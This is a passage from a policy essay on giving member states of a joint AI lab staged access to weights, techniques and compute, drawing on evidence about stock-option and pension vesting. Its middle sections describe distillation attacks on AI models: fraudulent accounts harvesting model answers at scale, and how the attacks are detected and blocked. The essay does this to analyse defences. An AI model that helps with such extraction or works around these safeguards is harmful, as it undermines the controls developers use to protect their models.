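The lab needs inspections seven times as effective in year four as in year one. Political pressure would probably work against this, since a state that had kept the rules for years would expect fewer inspections. Under a schedule that rose all the way to 0.8, a fully vested member would lose nothing by being expelled, so even perfect inspections would not deter it from breaking the rules. Vesting by verified compliance therefore has the same end-of-schedule problem as vesting by calendar, and it too needs a reserve or a rolling release.

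Inspectors also make mistakes, and a host might influence them. Suppose a member that obeys the rules has a 5% chance each year of losing its membership for good, through a wrong verdict or on the host's orders. Under the schedule that stops at 0.6, joining is then worth 6.2 instead of 7. If the lab never released any know-how, joining would be worth only 4.8, because a member that lost its access would have nothing to fall back on. Vested know-how protects members against unfair treatment, so they have a reason to want early releases even if they never intend to leave.

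Release by date protects members better against a biased inspector, because it needs no one's approval and the partners have to make a case to stop it. Its weakness is that a member who hides a breach still receives each release. A lab could combine release by date with inspection by fixing the dates and giving inspectors a few weeks before each one to object. The release would go ahead automatically unless they proved their case. The inspectors would need to be independent of the host for this to reassure members.

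An event at the lab could also trigger each release. If the lab released the know-how behind each model when the next model was ready, it would stop releasing when progress stopped, so its reserve would not run out as it would under fixed dates. But the techniques would age while the members waited for them, and a host that wanted to delay the members could say that the next model was not ready. Setting a latest date for each release would limit the delay but bring back some of the risk that the reserve runs out.

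## What employee equity and pensions show about staying and leaving

The five-year example used invented numbers, and its member left as soon as leaving was worth more than staying. Companies and armed forces have used vesting for decades, and economists have measured how real people respond to it. Most of the evidence comes from American firms and the American military.

### Executives whose options vested early

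A stock option is the right to buy a share at a set price, usually the market price on the grant date. It becomes valuable if the share price rises above that price. Options vest and can be forfeited in the same way as shares.

In December 2004 a new American accounting rule required companies to count stock options as an expense, including unvested options granted years earlier. A company could avoid the charge on its old options by letting them vest before the rule took effect. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) report in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* that 723 companies did so. On average, their chief executives' options vested 19 months sooner than planned. A chief executive who left could then keep about $0.8 million more in options, roughly a year's worth of equity pay. Because the companies did this to protect their reported profits, the episode comes close to an experiment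 on how removing a vesting schedule affects who leaves.

The companies that let options vest early may still have differed from the others in ways that also made executives leave. Jochem and colleagues addressed this by comparing companies with different deadlines. Companies whose financial year ended between June and December had to act in 2005, while those whose year ended between January and May had until 2006. Companies had chosen their year-ends long before, and the two groups had lost chief executives at the same rate until 2005. Departures rose first in the group with the 2005 deadline and a year later in the other.

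Jochem, Ladika and Sautner estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options vesting early raised chief executives' voluntary departure rate from 5% a year to 21.2%. Among a wider group of top executives, the rate rose from 8.8% to 21.3%. The effect was stronger for chief executives who would otherwise have waited longer for their options to vest and for those whose unvested options were worth more. In a 2015 draft, they also found no rise in departures among outside board members, who held little unvested equity. They caution that the estimate applies to companies whose decision to let options vest early depended on the deadline, and may not hold for companies that would never have done so.

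A fourfold rise is large, but even at the higher rate, almost four in five chief executives stayed for another year with much less to lose. They had salaries, status and future grants, and some presumably liked the job. A joint lab's members would also have reasons to stay that don't depend on the vesting schedule, such as hosted access and a vote. These reasons would be stronger for some members than for others, so a lab that released everything early would probably lose only some of its members.

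When these executives left, their companies' shares fell by 1.5% in the three days around the announcement, which erased $29 million of value on average, and finding a permanent successor took 106 days longer than at companies that had not changed their vesting. The companies then raised the pay of their remaining executives by 11% and paid new chief executives 32% more, compared with companies that had also let options vest early but lost no executives. Jochem and colleagues think boards learned from the departures what their executives could earn elsewhere. If one member left a joint lab, the others would similarly have a better idea of what they could get by leaving, and they might ask for better terms.

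Early vesting also changed how chief executives behaved while in office. Ladika and Sautner (2019), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, found that after the same accounting change, chief executives cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and sold more of their equity once their options had vested. A member state that had received everything might likewise stay in the lab but send fewer engineers, or press for quick products over the next long training run. The stay condition would not detect this, because it covers only whether a member leaves.

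### Departures that wait for the vesting date

Angela Ahrendts, the chief executive of the fashion company Burberry, announced in 2013 that she was leaving for Apple, but she stayed until a grant worth £8 million vested in June 2014. The grant delayed her departure but did not prevent it, and research on ordinary employees shows the same pattern on a larger scale.

Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018) tracked staff turnover at American workplaces in *The Option to Quit* after companies granted options to a broad group of employees. Such options typically vest in three years. In the year of a large grant and each of the next two years, the number of employees leaving fell by about 2% of the workforce. They calculate that if a company normally loses 20% of its staff each year and half the staff receive options, this amounts to a 20% fall in departures among option holders.

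In the fourth year, when the options had probably vested, turnover rose above its usual level, reversing 87% of the earlier fall. The table applies these figures to a company with 1,000 employees.

| Year | Departures without the grant | Departures with the grant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 180 |
| 2 | 200 | 180 |
| 3 | 200 | 180 |
| 4 | 200 | 252 |
| Total | 800 | 792 |

Over four years, the grant kept eight people out of 1,000 who would otherwise have left. Aldatmaz and colleagues conclude that options delay departures without permanently reducing them, but that a delay can be worth paying for when a company particularly needs its staff. A joint lab might be in that position during a long training run, when losing one member's chips or engineers would do the most harm.

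The grants reduced turnover only when the stock market had done well since the grant. After a poor market, the unvested options were worth little. Aldatmaz and colleagues take this as evidence that the options themselves caused the fall in turnover. The pattern also suggests that unvested access would do little to keep members in a lab whose models had fallen behind, which is when some of them would be most tempted to leave.

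*Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options* (Gong, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses records on individual employees to measure how long they delay quitting in order to vest. If people postpone quitting until their options vest, fewer than usual leave just before the vesting date and more than usual leave just after it, and the size of this bunch can be used to estimate how long they waited. The vesting dates were close to random, so other events in employees' lives should not have coincided with them. Option holders' quit rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after vesting, which implies a delay of three to five months. The bunching was larger among employees whose unexercised options were worth more.

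Three to five months is a short time in a career but a long time for model weights. Epoch AI estimates that free models catch up with the best closed ones in about four months, so a member that postponed its departure by that long would leave with weights that had lost most of their lead. Training methods keep their value longer, so the same delay would protect them much less.

### The twenty-year military pension

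The American military pension had one of the longest cliffs in any large organisation. Under the older rules, a soldier who left after 19 years received no pension. One who left after 20 immediately began receiving a pension worth half of their average basic pay over their three best-paid years, or 2.5% for each year of service. *Toward Meaningful Military Compensation Reform*, a 2014 report by RAND, a research institute that advises the Defense Department, found that only about 34% of officers and 14% of enlisted members served long enough to qualify.

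CNA's *Table B-40. Active Component Enlisted Members Continuation Rates, FY16* gives the share of enlisted members in each year of service who stayed in the 2016 fiscal year. The last column below shows how many of 1,000 recruits would remain if these rates applied throughout their careers. No real group of recruits would follow one year's rates exactly, and the departures include people the military discharged.

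| Year of service | Share who stayed on | Remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70.4% | 539 |
| 10 | 88.5% | 184 |
| 15 | 92.0% | 120 |
| 19 | 98.7% | 107 |
| 20 | 54.1% | 58 |
| 21 | 74.8% | 43 |

About as many service members leave in year 20 as in the previous seven years together. The share staying on drops in all four services, to between 49% and 61% at year 20. CNA's *Table B-40. Active Component Enlisted Members Continuation Rates, FY19* shows a similar drop, from 99.2% to 66.1%, but one row earlier, probably because CNA changed how it counted years.

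The pension gave people close to qualifying a strong reason to stay but had little effect on new recruits, most of whom left within a few years. RAND economist Beth Asch told Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2023 that offering recruits a benefit 20 years away was inefficient because they "discount the future very highly". Governments that face an election every four or five years may do the same. If so, a large release in a joint lab's tenth year would give a member in its second year little reason to stay.

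The drop at year 20 probably overstates what would happen in a lab, because soldiers could draw the pension only after leaving. A soldier who stayed for a 21st year earned full basic pay but gave up that year's pension, which was worth about half as much. A lab's member could use the weights it had received while remaining a member. Equity is a closer comparison, because an employee can keep or sell vested shares and stay in the job.

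RAND lists several objections to the old system. Most people who served received nothing from it, and much of the pay came later than young soldiers would have preferred, so the military had to spend more to keep them. The single vesting date also encouraged careers of the same length in every occupation, whether or not that suited the work. But RAND also credits the pension with keeping experienced mid-career staff, from whom the military picks its future leaders. In 2011 an advisory board proposed replacing the pension with savings accounts. RAND simulated the change and concluded that the military could keep its size and mix of experience only if it also changed other parts of its pay. Combining a smaller pension after 20 years with a savings account that vested earlier and extra payments during a career could maintain both at lower cost.

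The reform that took effect in 2018, described in the Department of Defense's *Assessing Implementation of the Blended Retirement System* (2024), follows that pattern. The pension still requires 20 years of service, but it has fallen to 2% of basic pay for each year, or 40% after 20 years. The government also pays up to 5% of basic pay into a savings account, which members can keep if they leave after 24 months. About 85% of the force serve that long. Between their seventh and twelfth years, members can also receive a bonus if they commit to at least three more years.

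The effect on staying is not yet clear. Members with fewer than 12 years of service at the end of 2017 could choose the new system, so none of them could reach 20 years before 2026, and most recruits who joined under it will not get there until 2038 or later. In a 2023 review of forecasts, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) expected a negligible effect on enlisted members and a substantial effect on officers from about the tenth year, which moderate bonuses could offset.

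A joint lab could copy the bonus by releasing a training method to members that committed money and chips for another three years. But the lab could not force a government to keep that promise the way the military can force a soldier to. Collecting part of the contribution before the release, as the teacher in Garicano and Rayo's model does, would be safer.

### New grants before the old ones run out

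Companies usually respond to departures after vesting by making new grants before the old ones fully vest. Suppose the engineer with 4,800 shares receives 1,200 more on each anniversary, and each new grant vests in equal parts over four years. The table shows how many shares she would forfeit by leaving just after each anniversary.

| Anniversary | First grant only | With a new grant each year |
|---|---|---|
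| 1 | 3,600 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 3,900 |
| 4 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 5 and later | 0 | 3,000 |

With the first grant alone, she would lose nothing by leaving after four years. With annual grants, some of her shares are always unvested. From the fifth year, 1,200 shares vest every year, the same number as under the first grant alone, so the company has to keep giving her shares at that rate for as long as it wants to keep her. She has the least to lose by leaving just before each new grant, when 1,800 of her shares are unvested.

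There is less evidence that repeated grants keep people permanently than there is on the effects of single grants. Aldatmaz and colleagues note that some companies made several large grants, and that a second one might hide some of the departures that would have followed the first. In their 2015 draft, Jochem and colleagues found that boards did not make new grants straight away to rebuild executives' unvested holdings after letting their options vest. They suggest that boards may have underestimated how many executives would leave. But the decision may also have been reasonable, since the researchers estimated the expected cost of extra departures at $5 million per company and the possible cost of missing profit forecasts at over $20 million.

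A joint lab's equivalent of new share grants is a rolling release. A company can grant new shares whenever its board agrees, but a lab has to develop a new model or technique before it can promise one. The company's new grants do leave existing shareholders owning a smaller part of it.

### Vesting at AI companies

Some AI companies have recently shortened the cliff, the time new employees must work before any of their equity vests. OpenAI cut its cliff from the usual 12 months to six in April 2025, and in December it told staff that it was ending it altogether. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) attributes this to a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed sources.

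OpenAI ended its one-year vesting cliff so that new employees could take risks without worrying that they might lose their jobs before earning any equity, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). Another motive was to win scarce engineers from other AI labs, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025). Walker, who works for Carta, which manages share ownership for start-ups, thinks most start-ups are unlikely to follow.

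Engineers whom several rich companies want can refuse to wait a year, while most start-up employees have to accept it. The states that a joint lab most needed could probably refuse too, so a cliff might apply only to members with little bargaining power. A reason similar to OpenAI's also applies to a joint lab. The lab needs members to raise concerns about the host state's safety practices, but a member that had paid for a year without receiving anything might avoid doing so for fear of losing its place.

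A case in China shows why employees dislike cliffs. A former employee of the social-media company Xiaohongshu says it dismissed him in 2020, eight days before the first half of his options were due to vest. Someone close to the company says the vesting date was about two months after he left. Another former employee settled a similar dispute for 660,000 yuan, according to TechNode's *Xiaohongshu faces renewed dispute over employee stock option vesting* (2026). These disputes don't prove that the company dismissed people to stop their options from vesting. But when half of a grant vests on a single day, any dismissal shortly before that day will look suspicious. A host state that expelled a member just before a large release would face similar distrust.

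Vested equity can also be less secure than it appears. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign an agreement, which included a promise not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should not have been in the documents. The company then told former employees that it would not enforce the clause. Even without enforcement, the clause could have pressured employees to sign, because they could not easily sell their shares in a private company and had reason to fear losing them.

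In a joint lab, hosted access, compute rights and votes would be as exposed to such a threat as the OpenAI employees' shares were, but a member's own copy of the weights would not be. A member worried about this would want vested benefits it could keep, but those would be the riskiest for the lab to release early.

### From employees to states

A rival company that wants to hire the engineer can pay her for the shares she would forfeit. Only a government or company with comparable technology could compensate a state for the access it would lose, but the United States could offer a member of a middle-power lab cheap access to its best models or first priority for chips. In a 2015 draft, Jochem and colleagues found that companies gave their remaining executives larger pay rises after a competitor poached one. The remaining members of a lab might similarly expect better terms after one of them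 accepted an outside offer.

Companies use vesting partly because the law gives them limited protection when staff move to a rival. *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) finds that when courts in some American states adopted a legal doctrine that makes such moves less likely, companies there granted fewer options, especially if they spent heavily on research and had rivals nearby. When a state later rejected the doctrine, they granted more. A joint lab would have almost no legal protection against a member that left with its secrets, so on this evidence it would have more reason than companies do to withhold some of those secrets.

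But the same lack of courts makes the promise of later benefits harder to believe. A former Xiaohongshu employee at least got a settlement through mediation.

Former employees who keep their shares still gain when the company does well. A state that left the project with the model weights would gain nothing from the lab's later success and might profit from its failure. Equity in the project, as MacAskill and Bostrom propose, would give a former member a reason to want it to succeed, though probably a weak one compared with the military value of a model.

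The studies also describe averages over hundreds of companies or thousands of people, whereas a joint lab might have nine members. If each member independently had a 5% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that all nine stayed that year would be 63%. At 21.2%, the higher rate for chief executives, the chance would be 12%. These figures show how much more a small group depends on every member, though the rates are not forecasts for states. A company can replace a chief executive in months, but a lab that lost the Netherlands or Japan might find no other country with the same place in the chip supply chain.

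Gong and colleagues found that vesting dates affected when employees quit voluntarily but not when they left for other reasons. Some states' departures would resemble the second kind. A state might have a new government that promised voters it would leave, face an ally's demand to withdraw, or be at war with another member. An engineer can weigh her unvested shares against the salary at another job, but a later release of models or know-how would not make up for a threat to a country's security. Vesting would not keep such a member in the lab, though it would limit how much the member had received by the day it left.

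## Whether weights, techniques and compute rights can be held back

A company can withhold an engineer's unvested shares completely, because they are only entries in its records until it delivers them. A joint lab has less control over its unvested benefits. In the five-year example, the lab kept a permanent reserve, but a member still left because 60% of the withheld know-how had leaked. How much is likely to leak depends on whether the lab is withholding weights, techniques or compute time.

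### Between hosted access and a full copy

A lab could add a stage between hosted access and the full weights by letting members fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own examples so that it handles their language or procedures better. Members would send their examples through an interface, and the lab would train and run the adapted model on its own machines. A member that left would keep its examples but lose the adapted model. The lab would need to test each adapted version because, as Özcan and colleagues note, fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it.

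The lab could also put encrypted weights on sealed hardware in the member's own data centre and renew the decryption key every few months. The member's questions would then stay in the country, and the lab could end access by letting the key expire. But the member would have the machine and could take as long as it liked to break the seal. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without a government's help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Here the member state would have a motive to steal the weights and would also control security at the data centre.

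Another step is to release a smaller model. Developers often make one by distillation, in which they train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher" model's answers to many questions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with four students trained on its answers, using AIME (a hard mathematics competition), MATH (a set of easier problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

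| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model solves 84% of the easier mathematics problems but only 29% of the hard ones. A lab that released its models from smallest to largest would therefore give away most routine ability at the start and hold back mainly the hardest reasoning. It could also release last year's full-size model, but free models would probably have overtaken it by then.

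A licence adds little protection to any of these releases. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models even though the licence prohibited it. The effect of vesting depends on what a member would still have after leaving.

| Form of access | What the member can do | What it keeps after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Use the model as the lab has set it up | Saved answers |
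| Fine-tuning through an interface | Adapt the model to its own work | Saved answers and its own examples |
| Sealed hardware at home | Run the model without sending questions abroad | A file it cannot open unless it breaks the seal |
| Weights of a smaller model | Run and modify the smaller model freely | The smaller model |
| Full weights | Run and modify the full model freely | The full model |

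### Copying a model through its answers

The saved answers in the first row are more valuable than they appear, because a member with hosted access could use them to distil the model without the lab's permission. The member would write questions in the areas it cared about, record the answers and train its own model to reproduce them. Answers that include the reasoning behind them are the most useful. The member would then normally continue training its model with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

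American developers have reported distillation of their models on a growing scale. OpenAI has complained of it since early 2025. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

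Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accused seven Chinese companies and gave figures for five. The last column spreads each total evenly over its period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
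| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February total, though Anthropic may also have become better at detecting them. The figures come from Anthropic, which is making the allegations. China has rejected them and threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

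People who follow the field disagree about how much the companies gained from distillation. Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, argue in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation is the core of these firms' strategy and makes development much faster and cheaper. As evidence, they list the American models that DeepSeek distilled to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about seven months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but could not have used it for the original R1.

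Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train open models, is more sceptical in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026). He thinks that distillation mainly gives a model its first reasoning habits, and that a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning still follows. He also reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distillation is a good way to start a reasoning model, but doubts that losing it would slow the Chinese companies much.

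Epoch AI takes a position between them. It estimates that distillation could let a developer match a model with several times less computing power, though it calls the evidence patchy. It doubts that the saving reaches tenfold, and it expects a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher to lose much of the teacher's range of abilities.

Even the sceptics' version would be a serious leak for a joint lab. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. That is 4 million answers if the average answer is 1,000 tokens long. A tax administration with 40,000 staff who each asked ten questions a day would receive that many in ten working days. Most of those answers would be poor training material, and Lambert says that finding good questions is now often the hardest part. But a limit on volume low enough to prevent distillation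 would probably also prevent a government from using the model for its work.

The lab would also find distillation harder to detect than Anthropic does. Anthropic looks for fake accounts, resold access and users in countries it does not serve, but a member state would have a real account and a right to use it. The lab could still look for large numbers of similar questions on a narrow subject, but it would be less likely to catch a member that trained on the ordinary traffic of its own ministries and companies. Some Chinese developers reportedly obtained Claude's answers in a similar way, by buying records of other people's conversations.

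### Defences against distillation

Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) that new methods had reduced the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 percent. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, specifies that this refers to Claude's reasoning. Distillers who cannot obtain the reasoning can still save the final answers, which Lambert considers much harder to train on.

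Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that the estimate comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company does not know how long the defences will last against new techniques. The defences also affect legitimate customers. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some requests its filters block, and several developers have had to change their software to fit the new restrictions.

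A joint lab would impose such measures on its owners. The American agencies go further and recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. If a joint lab did this, no member could be sure that the answers it received were sound. Abecassis and colleagues see this as one of the dangers of depending on a foreign supplier.

Withholding a whole model seems to work better than withholding particular skills. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 or its preview version to the general public, and it saw no attempts to distil either. Withholding particular skills gave mixed results. Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable's cyber skills because of the safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which it judged less well protected. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that a model trained on another model's answers can become more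 capable in biology or cyber operations even when those answers contain little about either subject. A lab therefore could not rely on blocking questions about a dangerous skill to withhold it.

Even with distillation, hosted access gives a member less than a copy of the weights would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly produce a model better than the best one available. A member that left would lose access to the teacher model the same day, and its distilled model would become outdated like any other. Hosted access from the first day still makes sense, but the lab should assume that each member will leave with a somewhat weaker version of every model it has used.

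### What seconded staff take home

Many of a joint lab's engineers would probably be on loan from member governments for a few years. Much of what they learned would be judgement, such as which measurements to trust, how to tell when a training run is going wrong, and which promising ideas have already failed. Epoch AI estimates that AI companies use most of their computing power on experiments and much less on the final training runs. The results are expensive to obtain but often short enough to remember. An engineer who knew that the lab had tried a method at large scale and found it useless could save her government the cost of repeating the test.

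Because a joint lab cannot make a researcher forget the techniques she learned there when she goes home, it could ask her to sign a confidentiality agreement, as companies do. A company that suspects a breach can sue in the country where its former employee works, but the lab would have to ask the courts or police of the state benefiting from her knowledge to enforce the agreement.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who became the head of Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, showed how one person can carry know-how out of a multinational project. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together through the company Urenco. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. In 1972 Khan joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam, a subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner. He was not a senior figure in the project, but he knew German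 and Dutch, and in 1974 he helped translate documents on an advanced German centrifuge at the plant in Almelo. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and knowledge of the firms that supplied the parts.

A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. By then Pakistan was enriching uranium. Khan's network later spread the leak beyond Pakistan by selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

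No vesting schedule among Urenco's three governments would have affected Khan, because he worked for a supplier and Pakistan was not a member. Even with the designs, Pakistan needed years to buy or make the components and get the machines to work. An AI lab's techniques would probably spread faster, because an engineer can try a training method as soon as she has enough chips.

### Compartments and their cost

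The usual defence is to divide a project into compartments, so that each person knows only what their work requires. A lab could go further than rotating engineers between teams by letting each member's staff work only on techniques their government had already earned access to.

Dividing a lab into sealed teams would slow research. Ninety engineers who can all talk to one another form 4,005 possible pairs, but nine sealed teams of ten form only 405, about a tenth as many. Most pairs have little to discuss, but nobody knows beforehand which conversations will matter. During the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves insisted on strict compartments, while Robert Oppenheimer secured freer discussion among the scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory because they needed to solve problems together. That freer discussion also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team there, pass details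 of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

Dividing access by nationality would cause another problem in a joint lab. An engineer from a member that had earned less access would be unable to read some of her colleagues' code, and her government would be paying her salary while its partners learned more from the project than it did. The lab could reduce this problem by sharing general methods with everyone and restricting only a few settings and datasets for the newest model. These few secrets would be easier to guard than a whole research programme, though each would keep its value for only a few months.

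Some know-how spreads without any secondment. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Companies that built reasoning models after OpenAI's o1 sometimes used several times less computing power. In both cases, part of what the followers learned was that the result was possible. A lab that gave members hosted access to a new kind of model would also show them that such a model could be built.

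Members may also learn directly from the models. Anthropic found that Alibaba had used Claude to develop training environments and work on new model designs, and that SenseTime had used it to write software for distillation. A member could ask the lab's own model for help building a rival to it. The model's answers would not cover every secret method its developers had used, but it would be a capable research assistant available to all members from the first day.

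*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development. Its purpose is different from that of vesting, but the same problem arises because people are harder to monitor than machines. For chips, it proposes finding the existing ones, tracking new ones through a concentrated supply chain and monitoring how their owners use them. For research, it relies on legal prohibitions, interviews and whistleblowers. A lab trying to find out whether a former member was using an unvested technique would have only these weaker methods.

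### Computing time

A lab can end compute rights on its own machines as quickly as it can end hosted access. The European Union already divides computing time between states by contribution. EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, paid half the cost of LUMI, a machine in Finland, and controls half its time. The countries that paid the rest share the other half according to what each contributed.

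A joint lab could add vesting to such a scheme. A member that paid a tenth of the costs might receive 4% of the computing time in its first year, 7% in its second and the full 10% from its third. Delaying access to computing time is less wasteful than delaying access to knowledge. Nobody gains when a member is kept from using a technique, but the lab can use withheld computing time to train its next model, which benefits every member.

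The lab could not recover computing time that a member had already used. A state that spent three years of its allocation training its own models could take those models home when it left, unless the lab required that they stay on the lab's machines. Compute rights also give some protection against distillation. Anthropic argues that copying a model at scale requires many advanced chips, so a state with few of its own would struggle to train a model on the answers it had saved.

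For chips in a member's own data centre, one proposed solution is an operating licence that expires. A protected circuit in the chip would let it run at full speed only while it held a valid licence, signed with a key that only the lab had. Each licence would cover a fixed period or a fixed amount of work, and the lab would issue new ones to members in good standing. If a member left, its chips would slow down or stop when the last licence ran out, without an inspector having to enter the country.

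The mechanism has the same weaknesses as sealed hardware. Its owner can attack it at leisure, and everyone has to trust the manufacturer. A single successful attack might also work on every chip of that type. The host could also refuse renewals in a dispute that had nothing to do with the lab. MacAskill's kill switches create a similar risk, but someone has to activate them, whereas an expiring licence stops the machines unless someone renews it. To protect members against the host, a lab could give several of them the power to issue renewals.

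US legislation has focused on a more modest requirement. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. An exporter could then learn that a chip had moved to a forbidden country, but the check would not stop the chip from working there. A joint lab would need chips that can be stopped from working, and a manufacturer willing to build them.

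Even without expiring licences, a supplier can release the chips themselves in blocks. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements. Approving purchases in blocks lets the American government refuse the next one if a buyer breaks the conditions, but the buyer keeps the chips it already has. Those chips resemble vested weights, except that nobody can copy them and they wear out.

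### Whether the lab can withhold what matters

Judged only by what a lab can withhold, compute rights suit vesting best, followed by weights and then techniques. The lab can cut off computing time at any moment. It can keep the full weights until it chooses to release them, though distillation can give others part of their value before then. It begins to lose control of its techniques when the first seconded engineer arrives.

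This order is awkward for vesting because techniques are what would let a member keep up after leaving, and in the five-year example they accounted for all of the gain from leaving.

The best evidence on how serious this is comes from Epoch AI's essay on whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can catch up by copying their techniques or distilling their models. It concludes that they probably cannot, and that computing power matters most. Copying helps them less because the leaders copy too. Even a company that learned all the new methods on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train a model with them, and the leaders would move ahead in the meantime. The essay acknowledges that its evidence is limited, and it covers rival companies, none of which had staff inside a competitor's laboratory as a member state would.

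Applied to a joint lab, the argument implies that leaked techniques do much less damage when the departing member has few chips. Suppose a departing state had a tenth of the lab's computing power, and the techniques it had copied made that power four times as effective. It could train models as if it had 40% of the lab's resources, so it would still fall behind. With a quarter of the lab's computing power, it could keep up for as long as the copied techniques remained current. In the five-year example, a fully vested member would do better to stay if a shortage of chips cut what it could earn alone by more than an eighth, even though the lab had no techniques left to withhold.

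A state can buy chips more easily than a leading developer's techniques. If a lab refused computing time to a former member, that member might rent the same amount from a cloud company. The refusal would give the lab strong leverage only if chips were scarce or the American government restricted their sale, and that leverage would then depend on American policy as much as on the lab's own vesting schedule. A lab led by the United States could coordinate its schedule with that policy. A partnership of middle powers would have to rely on the size of its shared computing cluster, which no member could afford to match alone.

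| Benefit | Can the lab withhold it until it vests? | Can the lab end it afterwards? | What could a departing member use instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute rights on the lab's machines | Yes | Yes | Chips it buys or rents, if it can get them |
| Weights | Mostly, apart from what distillation copies | No | Free models a few months behind |
| Techniques | Only in part, and at a cost to research | No | Published research and engineers it hires |

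The lab should therefore expect techniques to vest about as fast as people learn them, whatever date the agreement sets. It would gain most by scheduling compute rights over several years and strictly limiting who can see the few methods behind its next model. It would have the least leverage over a member with large computing resources of its own, which in most designs means the host.

This balance could change as AI systems do more of the research. Epoch AI expects leading companies to increasingly use their best models to speed up their own work, which could widen their lead even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. A lab's ability to build the next model would then depend more on chips and unreleased models, which it can withhold, and less on knowledge that engineers take home with them.

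## How staged sharing between states affected trust

Vesting requires the members of a joint AI lab to trust whoever controls the access they have not yet earned. The holder, usually the host state, could collect money, chips and engineers for three years and then withhold further access. Since 1945, governments have tried several times to share weapons technology, reactors, aircraft or legal rights in stages. The holders often failed to deliver, and the waiting states reacted in quite different ways.

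### Why a holder might stop releasing

In the five-year example with releases that stop at 0.6, a member in year three can earn 0.4 a year alone. Suppose the host then announces that it will release nothing more. Leaving is worth 4 to the member and staying is worth 7, so the member stays and keeps paying its dues, and the host loses nothing by breaking its promise.

The member does lose some protection, because the missing release leaves it less to fall back on if it is unfairly expelled. If the chance of unfair expulsion is 5% each year, the value of its position falls from 6.6 to 6.1, which is still far above 4.

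The stay condition therefore also works against members, because a member that would lose a lot by leaving cannot credibly threaten to leave if the host breaks a promise. In the example, the threat is credible only if the member could earn more than 0.7 a year alone. Otherwise the host needs another reason to keep its promises, such as the reaction of other members, court enforcement, or something the member can withhold in return.

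### American atomic information after 1945

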